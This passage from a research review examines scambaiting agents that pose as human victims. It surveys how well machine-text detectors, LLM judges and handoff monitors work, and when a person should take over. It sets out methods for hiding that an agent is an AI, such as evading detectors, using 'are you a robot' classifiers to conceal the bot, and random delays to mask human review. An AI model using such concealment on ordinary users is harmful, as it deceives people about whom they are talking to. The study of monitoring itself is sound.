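At 10 or 20 tokens, log-likelihood does no better than flagging 5% of texts at random, which would also give a recall of 5%. The fake victims' emails in Siadati and colleagues' data averaged 152 characters, or very roughly 35 to 40 tokens. Binoculars would detect perhaps a fifth of messages of that length.

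A threshold chosen on long texts can also fail badly on short ones. If the average score for human text stays the same at every length, the false-alarm rate at n tokens is

1 − Φ(z₁ · √(n/n₀)),

where n₀ is the length used to set the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. For a 5% threshold set at 200 tokens, z₁ is 1.645. At 10 tokens, the formula predicts a false-alarm rate of 36%, and Janga and Zhan measured 29% for Binoculars. Log-likelihood went the other way, to 1%, because short human texts looked less predictable than long ones.

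The proposed solution is to set a separate threshold for each text length and have the detector give no verdict when there is too little text. When required to reach 80% recall, the detector gave no verdict at any length up to 200 tokens. This avoids unreliable verdicts, but it wouldn't help anyone who has to decide whether to send a ten-word chat message.

Shortening texts affects detectors differently. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 72% to 32% when texts were cut to 50 words, while Binoculars stayed stable. Recall for RADAR, a trained detector, rose from 24% to 74%, but RADAR also flagged 61% of the human texts, so the increase did not mean better detection.

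#### Chat messages and whole conversations

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, tested messages much closer to those of a chat agent. They collected posts by real Telegram and Reddit users in 17 languages. One model wrote a persona for each user based on the user's past messages, and two others wrote replies as that user, about as long as the real ones. In some versions, the models also saw how the user had written in five similar discussions. The researchers replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks unless the real user also typed them.

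The researchers report each detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random machine message a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.681 and Binoculars 0.665, while a classifier trained on the researchers' own data reached 0.969. If the scores for human and machine messages follow normal distributions of equal width, then at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human messages, Fast-DetectGPT would catch about 16% of machine messages, Binoculars 15% and the trained classifier 84%.

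However, the trained classifier did far worse on tweets from real AI-powered bots, with an AUC of 0.714, or about 20% recall by the same conversion. An earlier study had identified these bots because they accidentally revealed themselves. Training helps most when the messages come from the same source as the training examples. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.88 for trained detectors on passages of only 25 to 50 characters, but all the passages came from scientific writing, and the researchers trained each detector on passages of the same length as those it was tested on.

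A detector that reads a whole conversation has much more text to work with. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, one with a human and one with a machine. GPTZero, a commercial detector, correctly picked the human in 89% of pairs when it saw only the messages from the human and the machine, not the judge's. The original human judges were right in 55% of the same pairs. When GPTZero had to classify each conversation separately, as a monitor would, its accuracy fell to 77%. DetectGPT did no better than chance.

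*SPADE* (2025) found that detection in dialogues improves as the chat history grows, though Hager and colleagues saw no simple relationship between length and accuracy. Even if more history helps, the software has to judge the agent's first few messages with little history available.

### A second language model as judge

A language model can read a draft together with the persona and the earlier messages, so it can look for problems of meaning as well as style. Hossain and colleagues use a model to score drafts for harm, and an operator could use one in the same way to score how human they seem.

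#### Judging whether a conversation sounds human

Early results were poor. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 500 transcripts of Turing tests, half of them with human participants. GPT-4 was right 36% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 65% for the people who had held the conversations. It judged real people to be human in 35% of cases and the best GPT-4 agent to be human in 71%.

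GPT-4 agreed with the original human judges in only 44% of cases, whether or not those judges were right. This result is more useful for scambaiting because the judges are the closest thing in the study to a suspicious scammer. A monitor based on GPT-4 would have let through many conversations that people found artificial and held many that they found convincing.

Newer models are much better on average. In Hager and colleagues' paired test, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, but their accuracy depended heavily on whether the machine had a persona. Opus 4.6 was right on 96% of the pairs in which the machine had no persona and 59% of those in which it played an introverted 19-year-old. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93% to 58%. Both were close to guessing on the kind of agent a scambaiter would use, even though these agents ran on older models than the judges.

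Models that listen to speech have done worse still. *Human or Machine?* tested nine of them on recordings from its spoken Turing test, and they averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. Several labeled nearly every dialogue human, so they would rarely raise an alarm if used as monitors.

#### Agreement with human raters

In other studies, models rate dialogue instead of predicting who wrote it. These studies report the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

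- In *StoryMI* (2026), a study of generated therapy conversations, the correlations for naturalness and coherence were below 0.1. They were higher for whether a conversation had depth (0.33) and made progress (0.36).
- In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest judge, but its correlation with people was only 0.35 for style, even after the researchers had spent considerable effort on the prompt.
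- In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's ratings of answers by role-playing agents had correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose own ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with each other.

The last result shows that models can match human raters on some tasks, but agreement was poor on naturalness and style, the qualities that matter most here. Operators would have to test a judge on their own agent's messages rather than rely on a good score from elsewhere.

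#### Checking a reply against the persona

Consistency with the persona is easier to check because there is something to compare the reply with. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a judge that compares a new reply with a reference, such as the persona or an earlier message, and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they aren't. If the persona is a vet in Ohio and the draft mentions a shift at the bank, the judge should return 0.

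Such a judge can only use the facts it receives. If the agent invents a sister called Karen in the first week and the software doesn't save this, the judge won't detect the contradiction when the agent calls her Susan in the third.

Models are less reliable at recognising whether a line fits a character. *PersonaEval* (2025) used dialogues from novels, scripts and videos to test whether models could identify the speaker. The best models were right about 69% of the time, compared with 91% for people. In *Persistent Personas?*, a model and a person agreed almost perfectly about refusals but much less (kappa 0.44) about how well answers followed role-specific instructions. Current models may have narrowed this gap, but they probably still catch a reply that names the wrong employer much more easily than one in the wrong tone of voice.

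#### Preference for model-written text

A judge may also overrate text that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it apparently comes from the text itself. The judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, but that figure includes their own answers.

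If models share a taste in writing, a judge from a different company might approve the same smooth, slightly overhelpful reply that makes a scammer suspicious. Switching companies would work if each model mainly preferred its own writing, but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier data, finds no detectable preference for a judge's own model and attributes the bias to a shared taste. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, even from outside their family.

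### Reading suspicion in the scammer's messages

A monitor can also scan the scammer's messages and bring in a person when the scammer seems to doubt the victim. This requires no prediction of which signs will raise suspicion, because the scammer has already reacted.

Direct questions are fairly easy to detect. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) collects over 2,500 ways to ask "Are you a robot?" to help chatbots recognise the question and answer it honestly. A scambaiter would use the same software to conceal the chatbot. On new phrasings from crowd workers, hand-written grammar rules never gave a false alarm but caught only 47.6% of the questions. BERT, a small language model trained on the dataset, caught 93.7% with a precision of about 96%.

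The precision would be lower in practice, because nearly two in five of these test messages asked whether the other side was a machine, a higher share than in real conversations. BERT also missed some direct questions with odd spelling, such as "r u an machine". Gros and colleagues labelled indirect tests like "if you are human, tell me your shoe size" as ambiguous, though a scambaiter would want to know about them.

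Accusations of being a bot can be ambiguous too. For *You are a Bot!* (2023), two annotators labelled 2,000 Twitter replies and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82. They counted a reply as no accusation if it was unclear without the rest of the conversation. A classifier trained on such labels learns to ignore accusations that depend on context.

Doubt that a scammer never states openly is even harder to detect. The closest well-measured problem is detecting frustration in customer service. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) studied this in 555 conversations with an automated booking and reception system. The company's existing monitor looked for swearing, insults and other negative words. All its flags were correct, but it caught only 1% of the frustrated customers, who more often just repeated their request.

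When GPT-4o read whole conversations, it caught 96% of those that contained frustration, with a precision of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. Adding two examples to the prompt raised the precision to 92% but lowered the recall to 66%. The rates without the examples imply that about a third of the conversations contained frustration. If only 5% did, the precision without the examples would be about 23%.

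Even the three human annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48. Suspicion is probably harder to label than frustration, because a scammer who hopes to continue the scam has a reason to hide their suspicion. GPT-4o also did poorly on conversations of three turns or fewer, and scammers may begin screening their victims that early.

Suspicion isn't always a reason for a person to take over. *ScamChatBot* (2024) studied scammers who offer to recover social media accounts, and reviewed 45 of its system's conversations with them. In three, the scammer complained about talking to a robot or having their time wasted, but still gave their payment details afterward.

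This kind of monitor also acts too late to stop the reply that caused the suspicion. It can only hold the next reply, and it doesn't help if the scammer leaves without responding.

### Machine-written and suspicious are different targets

A perfect detector of machine-written text would flag all 1,000 of the invented drafts from earlier, because a model wrote all of them. Its recall for bad drafts and its false-alarm rate would both be 100%. Only 50 of the drafts were bad, so its precision would be 5%. A person would have to check every draft, as in message approval.

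An imperfect detector could still be useful if the drafts it rated most machine-like were also the ones that worried scammers. The evidence on this is mixed. Rathi and colleagues found that the GPT-4 agent that did best at fooling people wrote text about as predictable as human text, and the log-likelihood method classified only 47% of its transcripts correctly. Both this simple detector and human judges often misclassified that agent, possibly for the same reason.

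In Hager and colleagues' test, human judges picked the real person only 40% of the time when the machine had a persona, but GPTZero remained about as accurate as it was without one. It was detecting something in the text that the judges either didn't notice or didn't treat as a sign of a machine. Used as a monitor, GPTZero would have flagged many of the agent's most convincing conversations.

Readers may not even consider that a machine wrote a message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people rated the writer of a message after learning that a person wrote it, that AI generated it, or that the writer might have used AI. The last group's ratings were much closer to those for human writing. The researchers calculated from these ratings that the group had put the chance of AI use at only about 19%. Scammers are surely warier than these participants, but the study shows that a machine-written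 message can raise little suspicion even when readers know AI is a possibility.

Detectors of machine text can also miss replies that are suspicious for other reasons. If a person takes over the conversation and forgets the persona's job, a good detector will pass the message because a human wrote it, but the scammer may still conclude that the victim is fake.

A monitor should instead estimate how likely a reply is to make this particular scammer suspicious, given the conversation so far. Very little data exists for training one. Turing test verdicts measure suspicion, but they come from study participants and usually cover a whole conversation, so they don't show which reply caused the suspicion. Operators' edits, such as those Siadati and colleagues recorded, show only which drafts operators disliked. A scammer's silence is a poor sign of suspicion because it has too many other possible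 causes. Satyam and colleagues include suspicion in their formal model but assume how it arises instead of measuring it. They also expect scammers to get better at recognising baiters as their tools improve. If that happens, labelled data would slowly go out of date.

### What a proper test would record

To test a monitor against real scammers, an operator would have to save each draft reply and the monitor's other inputs, including the persona, the local time and the earlier messages. The operator would also have to save the monitor's score from before the reply was sent, any changes a person made, the time of sending, the scammer's next message and how long it took to arrive. Two people who didn't know the score could then rate the scammer's message for signs of doubt, and the operator could report how often they agreed.

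The operator would also have to send some flagged drafts unchanged, because if a person fixes every one, nobody learns whether the scammer would have minded the original. The software could choose a random share to send as written, excluding any that might cause harm or that openly reveal an AI wrote them. It would treat unflagged drafts the same way, so that the two groups differed only in whether the monitor had flagged them.

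If scammers showed new doubt after 10% of flagged drafts and 2% of unflagged ones, a study with about 140 replies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more replies if many came from the same conversations, but CHATTERBOX sent thousands of messages in seven weeks, so collecting enough should be feasible.

The test data should also come from different scam groups than the data used to build the monitor. Scammers often reuse scripts, and a classifier could learn to recognise the script instead of the scammer's suspicion. It would also help to record whether the scammer eventually disclosed an account, since some do so even after calling the victim a robot.

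The results should include recall, because a monitor can miss most of the replies that lead to doubt even when the replies it flags are much riskier than the rest. If the monitor in the example flagged 100 drafts out of 1,000, 10 of those would lead to doubt, as would 18 of the other 900. The flagged replies would be five times as risky as the rest, but the monitor would have caught only 10 of the 28 replies that led to doubt, a recall of 36%.

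## When to hand over: evidence from customer service and the cost of false alarms

If a monitor estimates a reply's risk at 5%, the operator still has to decide whether that is high enough to interrupt someone. Scambaiting researchers have published little on how to set this threshold, but customer-service researchers have labelled the points in thousands of conversations where a person should have taken over.

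### Labelling the messages that need a person

In the task known as machine-human chatting handoff, a model reads a conversation one message at a time and labels each message "normal" or "transferable", meaning that a person should take over. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, built the first public dataset for this task from 7,500 conversations between shoppers and a chatbot on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. Five experts marked a message as transferable if the customer asked for a person, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and sometimes if either side repeated itself. They labelled about 19% of messages transferable, and more than nine in ten conversations contained at least one transferable message.

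In one conversation, a customer asked how to get a "buy one get one free" offer, and the chatbot replied with a long message about promotions and rules. The customer then wrote that they didn't understand how to place an order, and eventually asked, "Is any human here?" The experts marked all three messages. The chatbot's long reply is the most useful one to detect, because a transfer at that point would have spared the customer the rest of the exchange.

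The researchers' model, DAMI, is designed to detect difficult messages, on the theory that chatbots struggle with hard questions and customers with long, complicated answers. It represents each word by its meaning, its position in the message and its part of speech, so it can detect message length and grammar. It also multiplies each word's importance score by one minus the word's normalised frequency, which gives rare words more weight. Customers write shorter messages than chatbots, so DAMI learns separate settings for each.

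DAMI also compares each message with all the earlier ones, which helps it detect when a conversation keeps returning to the same points. It adds a score for emotion as well. It doesn't use later messages, so it could run during a live conversation.

The researchers measured DAMI's accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. DAMI scored 67% on conversations about clothing and 69% on conversations about makeup, while the best competing method on each scored 62%. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of DAMI's flags would be wrong and it would miss about a third of the messages that needed a person. Its score fell by two to five points without the difficulty signal and by about four to six without the comparison with earlier messages, so repetition seems to have been the more useful sign.

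### Giving credit for a slightly early transfer

F1 treats a transfer one message too early as a complete mistake. Liu, Gao and colleagues therefore proposed a score called Golden Transfer within Tolerance, or GT-T, which gives partial credit for near misses. It matches each predicted transfer with the best-fitting correct one and gives it

exp(−d² / [2T²(1 − λs)])

points, where d is the number of messages between them and T is the tolerance. The value of s is 1 if the prediction is late and −1 if it is early, and λ, a number between −1 and 1, sets how much worse one is than the other. The conversation's score is the average over all predicted transfers. If no transfer was needed, the model gets 1 for predicting none and 0 for predicting any.

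Suppose the sixth message needs a person and the model flags the fifth. With λ at 0, the prediction scores 0.61, 0.88 or 0.95 for a tolerance of 1, 2 or 3, while its F1 is 0. Flagging the seventh message would score the same, and the researchers used this setting for their main results. That may be acceptable in a shop, where a customer can put up with one more bad answer. In scambaiting, the agent would already have sent the reply that exposes it. Setting λ to 0.9 with a tolerance of 1 would fix this, because a transfer one message early would still score 0.77, while one message late would score less than 0.01.

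GT-T has another weakness that changing λ can't fix. It averages only over the transfers that the model predicts, so it doesn't penalise missed ones as long as the model predicts at least one. In the conversation about the free offer, a model that flagged only "Is any human here?" would get a perfect score, even though a simple keyword search could flag that message and the customer had already been frustrated for several messages.

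### Adding satisfaction and labour cost

A year later, *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduced RSSN, a model trained to predict both transfers and the customer's final satisfaction rating. Both depend on how the customer feels at each point, so learning one should help with the other. RSSN estimates satisfaction at each message, but it uses only the estimates for the customer's messages to predict transfers. The chatbot's messages never openly express dissatisfaction, so estimates for them would mostly add noise.

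The researchers also found that conversations with later transfer points tended to get lower ratings. This fits the idea that delay annoys customers, but people already annoyed near the end of a conversation will give low ratings anyway.

Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, designed an add-on for both models, trained to keep the expected cost of human work low. When added to RSSN, it also keeps a running estimate of the customer's mood, giving recent messages the most weight. A bad mood raises the probability of a transfer and a good mood lowers it.

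The table shows the published scores, with GT-T at a tolerance of 1.

| Model | Conversations | Messages needing transfer | F1 | GT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMI, clothing | 3,500 | 19% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
| DAMI, makeup | 4,000 | 19% | 69.3% | 71.8% |
| RSSN, clothing | 10,000 | 7% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| RSSN, makeup | 3,540 | 8% | 65.9% | 75.1% |
| RSSN with add-on, clothing | 10,000 | 7% | 67.9% | 79.6% |
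| RSSN with add-on, makeup | 3,540 | 8% | 64.8% | 79.4% |

The add-on appears to lower F1, but Zhong and colleagues count their results as an improvement because RSSN scored only 67.1% and 63.5% when they ran it themselves. Differences this small may depend mostly on who trains the model.

Their measure of labour cost can also improve without any labour being saved. "Invalid cost" is the share of a model's errors that are needless transfers, and the add-on lowered it for DAMI from 59.0% to 53.4% on clothing and from 56.6% to 54.2% on makeup. But the share also falls when a model misses more necessary transfers. A model that makes 59 needless transfers and misses 41 necessary ones has an invalid cost of 59%. If it misses another 10, the figure falls to 53.6%, although the model saves no labour and serves customers worse. The number of needless transfers per thousand messages would be a better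 measure for an operator.

All three studies tested small, now outdated neural networks on finished conversations, so no customer was actually transferred.

### How language-model agents decide to transfer

The simplest method with a language model is to let it decide when to hand over. *Mix-Ecom* (2025), a benchmark of online-shopping conversations, gives the model a "switch_to_human" tool and instructions to use it when its other tools can't solve the problem or when the customer shows strong negative emotions.

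This relies on the model's own judgment of when it needs help, which varies a lot between models. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then choose between acting on the prediction and handing the case to a person. The researchers also told the models how accurate a simple rule was for that kind of case. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its cases when the rule's accuracy was about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano, from the same family, still handed over half at 91%. Switching an agent to a different model may therefore make it hand over far more or far less often, even with identical instructions.

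Operators can also take the final decision away from the model. In the customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), the model's signals can only prompt a proposal to transfer. Fixed rules then determine whether the transfer happens, based on counts of requests for clarification and requests for a person. These counts reset when the subject changes, so a misunderstanding about a delivery doesn't trigger a transfer in a later conversation about a refund.

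The British bank NatWest uses a separate language-model agent to decide when to hand a chat to a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's chat service for people reporting fraud, in which this agent looks for customers who want to leave the chat or seem vulnerable. Its precision and recall both exceeded 90%, but the test used fixed trigger phrases, and real customers may only hint at either. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate conversations for frustration and empathy, it agreed with the bank's experts only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

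#### Transfers in real chats at Alibaba

The best evidence from real customers comes from a field experiment on Taobao in August 2024. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,069 chats handled by a language-model agent under a worker's supervision. One monitor checked for frustration and other negative emotions, and another checked whether the customer now wanted something the agent couldn't do. Workers could also take over at any time.

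| What happened | Share of chats |
|---|---|
| A monitor found that the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% |
| A monitor found frustration or doubts about the service | 8.6% |
| The worker took over before any alert | 12.3% |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% |

The company chose these chats because they seemed simple enough for the agent, but a person took over about two-thirds of them. A current model would surely finish more of them alone.

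The 8.6% are the most relevant to scambaiting because they include customers who had begun to doubt the identity or competence of whoever was answering. These alerts tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already upset, and workers had the least success with conversations they took over at that stage. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so much earlier. They may have noticed signs that the monitor missed, or just acted sooner on the same signs.

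#### Waiting for a tense moment to pass

Stepping in early also has a downside, because many worrying moments resolve themselves. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, studied this in arguments on r/ChangeMyView, where a monitor tries to raise an alarm before someone makes a personal attack. Nine volunteers did the same task, reading 84 conversations one comment at a time. By their second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6% of the conversations that stayed civil, compared with 36.2% for the best existing model.

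On average, the volunteers raised alarms at a lower level of tension than the model did, by the model's estimate, so they weren't waiting for stronger evidence. They were better at judging which tense moments would pass. Tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms but only 24% of the volunteers'. Their patience also meant that they caught only 56% of the conversations that ended in an attack.

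Kim and colleagues then had software simulate possible next comments and delay the alarm if a recovery looked plausible. This greatly reduced false alarms without lowering overall accuracy. A scambaiting system could do the same before a full handover, since a scammer's doubts sometimes pass too. But it would have to stop a bad draft right away, before the scammer reads it.

### What carries over to scambaiting

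The basic method carries over well to scambaiting. An operator could have people label old conversations message by message, train a model on the labels and score it with a version of GT-T that penalizes late transfers. Fixed counters would also work, and CHATTERBOX already uses one.

The customer service labels don't carry over to conversations with scammers, because they depend on what customers complain about. Customers who are unhappy with a chatbot have good reason to say so, since complaining may get them a person. A scammer who suspects a bot gains nothing by complaining and can leave, or keep going in the hope of being wrong. A model trained on customer service would therefore rely on complaints that scammers may never make.

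The two settings also differ in what counts as a bad reply. An answer that ignores the question is a failure in customer service, but a confused pensioner talking to a scammer might well give one. Lenny, a recorded old-man character from 2009, kept callers on the line for ten minutes on average with unhelpful answers. A prompt, complete and well-organised answer would please a customer but might make a scammer suspicious. DAMI treats long replies as a warning sign, which might still be useful, since a reply that is tiring to read is often also too long for a chat.

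Bad replies are probably much rarer in scambaiting as well, at least with a good agent. If DAMI had a precision and recall of 67% on Liu, Gao and colleagues' clothing data, where 19% of messages needed a person, its false-alarm rate would be about 8%. If only 2% of replies were bad, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 15%.

Unlike a company, a scambaiter has to hide the handover, so besides wasting someone's time, every needless handover gives the scammer a chance to notice a change in the victim.

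### A rule for when to call a person

An operator can weigh these costs with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a reply will expose the agent, and L the loss if it does. The expected loss from sending the reply without review is p·L. If a person steps in, this costs c in attention, and the person prevents the exposure with probability r. The expected cost is then c + p·(1 − r)·L. Calling the person is worthwhile if this is less than p·L, which simplifies to

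p·r·L > c.

Dividing by r·L gives a threshold for p of c/(r·L). For example, suppose a review takes one minute, reviewers fix 80% of the bad replies they see, and the operator would spend 30 minutes of a person's time to avoid an exposure. The threshold is then 1/(0.8 × 30), or about 4%, so the monitor should hold a reply that has a 5% chance of being bad.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use the same rule with r equal to 1, because they assume the person always gets it right. Scambaiters can't assume this, since a reviewer may not notice what is wrong with a draft.

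L is small if the bot is exposed in the second message, because the operator can easily start again with another scammer. It is large after three weeks of chat, when the scammer is about to send a bank account number. The threshold should therefore fall as the conversation becomes more valuable. L should also allow for scammers who notice a bot and carry on anyway, as some did with Bajaj and Edwards' system.

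The time c depends on what the person has to do. Approving a draft may take a minute, while taking over the conversation may need an hour spread over the following days. If L is 120 minutes and r is 80%, the threshold is about 1% for holding a draft for approval and 63% for a handover. Most flags should therefore lead to a quick review and only a few to a handover.

#### When the person makes things worse

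The rule assumes that a person never spoils a good reply. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption in a similar rule for a small model that can pass its work to a stronger one. The stronger model may fail at something the small one would have got right. In the simplest case, with no work left for the small model to do, it should pass the task on only if

(q − b)·L > c,

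where q and b are the chances that the stronger and the smaller model succeed.

The scambaiting rule needs a similar correction. If h is the chance that a person turns an acceptable reply into one that exposes the agent, the rule becomes

[p·r − (1 − p)·h]·L > c.

Even a small h matters, because most replies are acceptable. With p at 5% and r at 80%, raising h from 0 to 2% lowers the expression in square brackets from 0.040 to 0.021, which removes about half of the benefit. If p is 2% instead, the expression becomes negative, and calling a person would do harm even if their time were free. h should be close to zero for a reviewer who only approves or rejects drafts, and will be higher for someone who takes over and has to imitate the persona.

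#### Putting a price on errors

L is usually the hardest number to estimate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated it for a system that uses language models to moderate online content and passes doubtful cases to people. They calculated the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly pay, and the cost of an error as the expected loss of business from customers who leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an error.

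If the reviewer is always right, human review is worthwhile only when the model is at least 64% likely to be wrong. However, the cost formula double-counts each error the reviewer catches, once as a loss avoided and again as a saving. This cuts the threshold to 32%, so the system would send people many cases that aren't worth reviewing.

Scambaiters have no sales figures, but they could estimate how many minutes of work it usually takes to get another conversation to the same stage. L and c would then both be in minutes and easy to compare. This estimate leaves out harm to an innocent person, which an operator may reasonably refuse to express in minutes.

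### Why the probability has to be calibrated

The rule compares p with a fixed number, so p has to be a real probability. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the replies to which it assigns a 5% chance of exposing the agent would expose it. A monitor can rank replies perfectly from safest to riskiest and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it doubles every probability.

Scambaiting monitors are especially likely to have this problem because bad replies are rare. A developer might train one on equal numbers of good and bad replies so that it has enough bad examples to learn from. If only 2% of real replies are bad, its scores will be far too high. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. To correct for the rarity of bad replies, the developer multiplies these odds by 2/98, which gives about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 16%. Without the correction,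 the monitor would hold many replies that aren't worth a reviewer's time.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant error in p, in either direction, raises the expected cost because the system calls people too often or too rarely. In their tests, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini appeared to estimate its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but for individual types of case it was off by as much as 38 points in one direction and 27 in the other.

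Telling a model the costs helps only if it can use them to decide. The researchers told Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, that a wrong action cost four times as much as calling a person. Its share of right choices rose only from 62% to 64%. With extended reasoning as well, it reached 79%, and GPT-5-mini reached 87%.

Further training made the small model almost perfect at applying the rule, even on a type of task it had not practised, but only when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned the arithmetic but not the harder task of estimating accuracy, which a scambaiting monitor would have to do because nobody would supply the figure.

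Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve this. Bachar and colleagues note that studies consistently find such answers poorly calibrated. They instead trained a small classifier to predict when the moderation model was wrong, using the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the evidence or the policy unclear. They then adjusted the classifier's scores to match how often the model was right.

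Shaikh also proves an upper limit on the loss a badly calibrated estimate can cause, and concludes that improving the estimate matters more than refining the rule. The operator of a scambaiter therefore needs to record how scammers reacted to replies with a score of 5%, including some that no person corrected. This is one more reason to send a random sample of flagged drafts unchanged.

### A worked example

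In this invented example, a fairly good agent writes 1,000 replies, of which 20 are bad. A fairly good monitor, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, flags 16 of the bad replies and misses 4. It also flags 49 of the 980 acceptable replies, so its precision is about 25% (16 of 65 flags).

Suppose again that a review takes one minute, reviewers fix 80% of the bad replies they see, and an exposure costs as much as 30 minutes of work. The table compares the operator's options.

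| | Full automation | Selective escalation | Message approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts reviewed | 0 | 65 | 1,000 |
| Bad replies sent | 20 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Reviewing time in minutes | 0 | 65 | 1,000 |
| Loss from exposures in minutes | 600 | 216 | 120 |
| Total cost in minutes | 600 | 281 | 1,120 |

Selective escalation is by far the cheapest option. Message approval prevents about three more exposures, but each one takes nearly five hours of extra reading, which makes message approval worse than no review at all.

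The best policy depends on L, the loss from an exposure in minutes. A flagged reply has a 25% chance of being bad, so reviewing it is worthwhile once L exceeds about 5 minutes. An unflagged reply has a 0.4% chance, so reviewing it is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 290 minutes. Between those thresholds, selective escalation is best. Below them, the operator should let the agent run alone, and above them, a person should read every reply.

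Many scambaiting conversations probably fall within this range, but a long one about to produce a bank account could be worth more than five hours of work. An operator could switch that conversation to message approval and leave the others alone. The same reasoning supports CHATTERBOX's rule that a person approves the first ten interactions. At that stage the other party may still be innocent, and a mistake could do much more harm than losing a scammer.

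#### False alarms per conversation

Even a 5% false-alarm rate makes at least one false alarm likely in a long conversation. If false alarms occur independently, the chance of none in 40 acceptable replies is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. About 87% of such conversations would have at least one, and the average across all of them would be two.

In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain personas' conversations. A persona who writes unusually formal English might set off the monitor every day, while another never does. Fewer conversations would then have any false alarms, but those that did would have many. The operator could reduce false alarms by adjusting the threshold for the personas that trigger them often.

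Too many false alarms also make people trust a monitor less. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 62% of the users of a tool that warned of heated arguments named false alarms as a common problem. If reviewers stop reading closely as a result, r falls and every later flag becomes less useful.

#### Reviewing time and waiting time

For every 1,000 replies, a person would need a little over an hour to review the 65 flagged drafts. CHATTERBOX sent 10,480 messages in seven weeks, so a monitor like this would have produced about 14 flags a day, which one person could easily handle. At the 6,000 drafts an hour estimated earlier for Commonwealth Bank, it would produce 390 flags an hour, which would take six or seven people reading without a break.

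Such a team would need spare capacity, because flags don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before one reviewer gets to a draft is roughly

s·u / (1 − u),

where s is the average review time and u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With one-minute reviews and 30 flags an hour, the reviewer is busy half the time and drafts wait about one minute. With 54 flags an hour, drafts wait 9 minutes, and with 57 they wait 19. Three more flags an hour more than double the wait.

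When the queue gets long, the reviewer should start with the drafts with the highest p·r·L, not the oldest ones. The operator can also raise the threshold for a while, since each extra flag now delays all the drafts behind it in addition to taking a minute to read.

People can respond quickly if they are already on duty. In the Alibaba experiment, workers who had taken over a chat replied after about 20 seconds on average and typically had around three chats open at once. A 20-second wait is short enough for text chat but far too long for a phone call.

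Even in text, the wait for human review can reveal the agent. A good monitor flags replies to awkward questions more often than replies to small talk, so a scammer may notice that the victim takes a minute to answer a question about dinner but fifteen minutes to answer "are you real?" The software can hide this pattern by also delaying ordinary replies at random, provided those delays often last as long as a review.

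## Whether human intervention improves the outcome

The rule for calling a person depends on how often that person prevents an exposure (r) and how often they spoil a good reply (h). The examples so far used invented values for both. Many scambaiters expect human intervention to help. One participant in *Beyond the Prank* said that scammers "catch on very quickly" to predictable automation. Some others hesitated to let software replace their direct contact with scammers.

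The best evidence from real scammers comes from the email deployment that Siadati and colleagues analysed, because its operators could edit the agent's replies in one period but not in the other. They conclude that human oversight provides "a small but measurable benefit", but their figures show no reliable increase in the number of accounts obtained, and the apparent gain in speed may come from the length of the two periods.

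### Edited and unedited replies to real scammers

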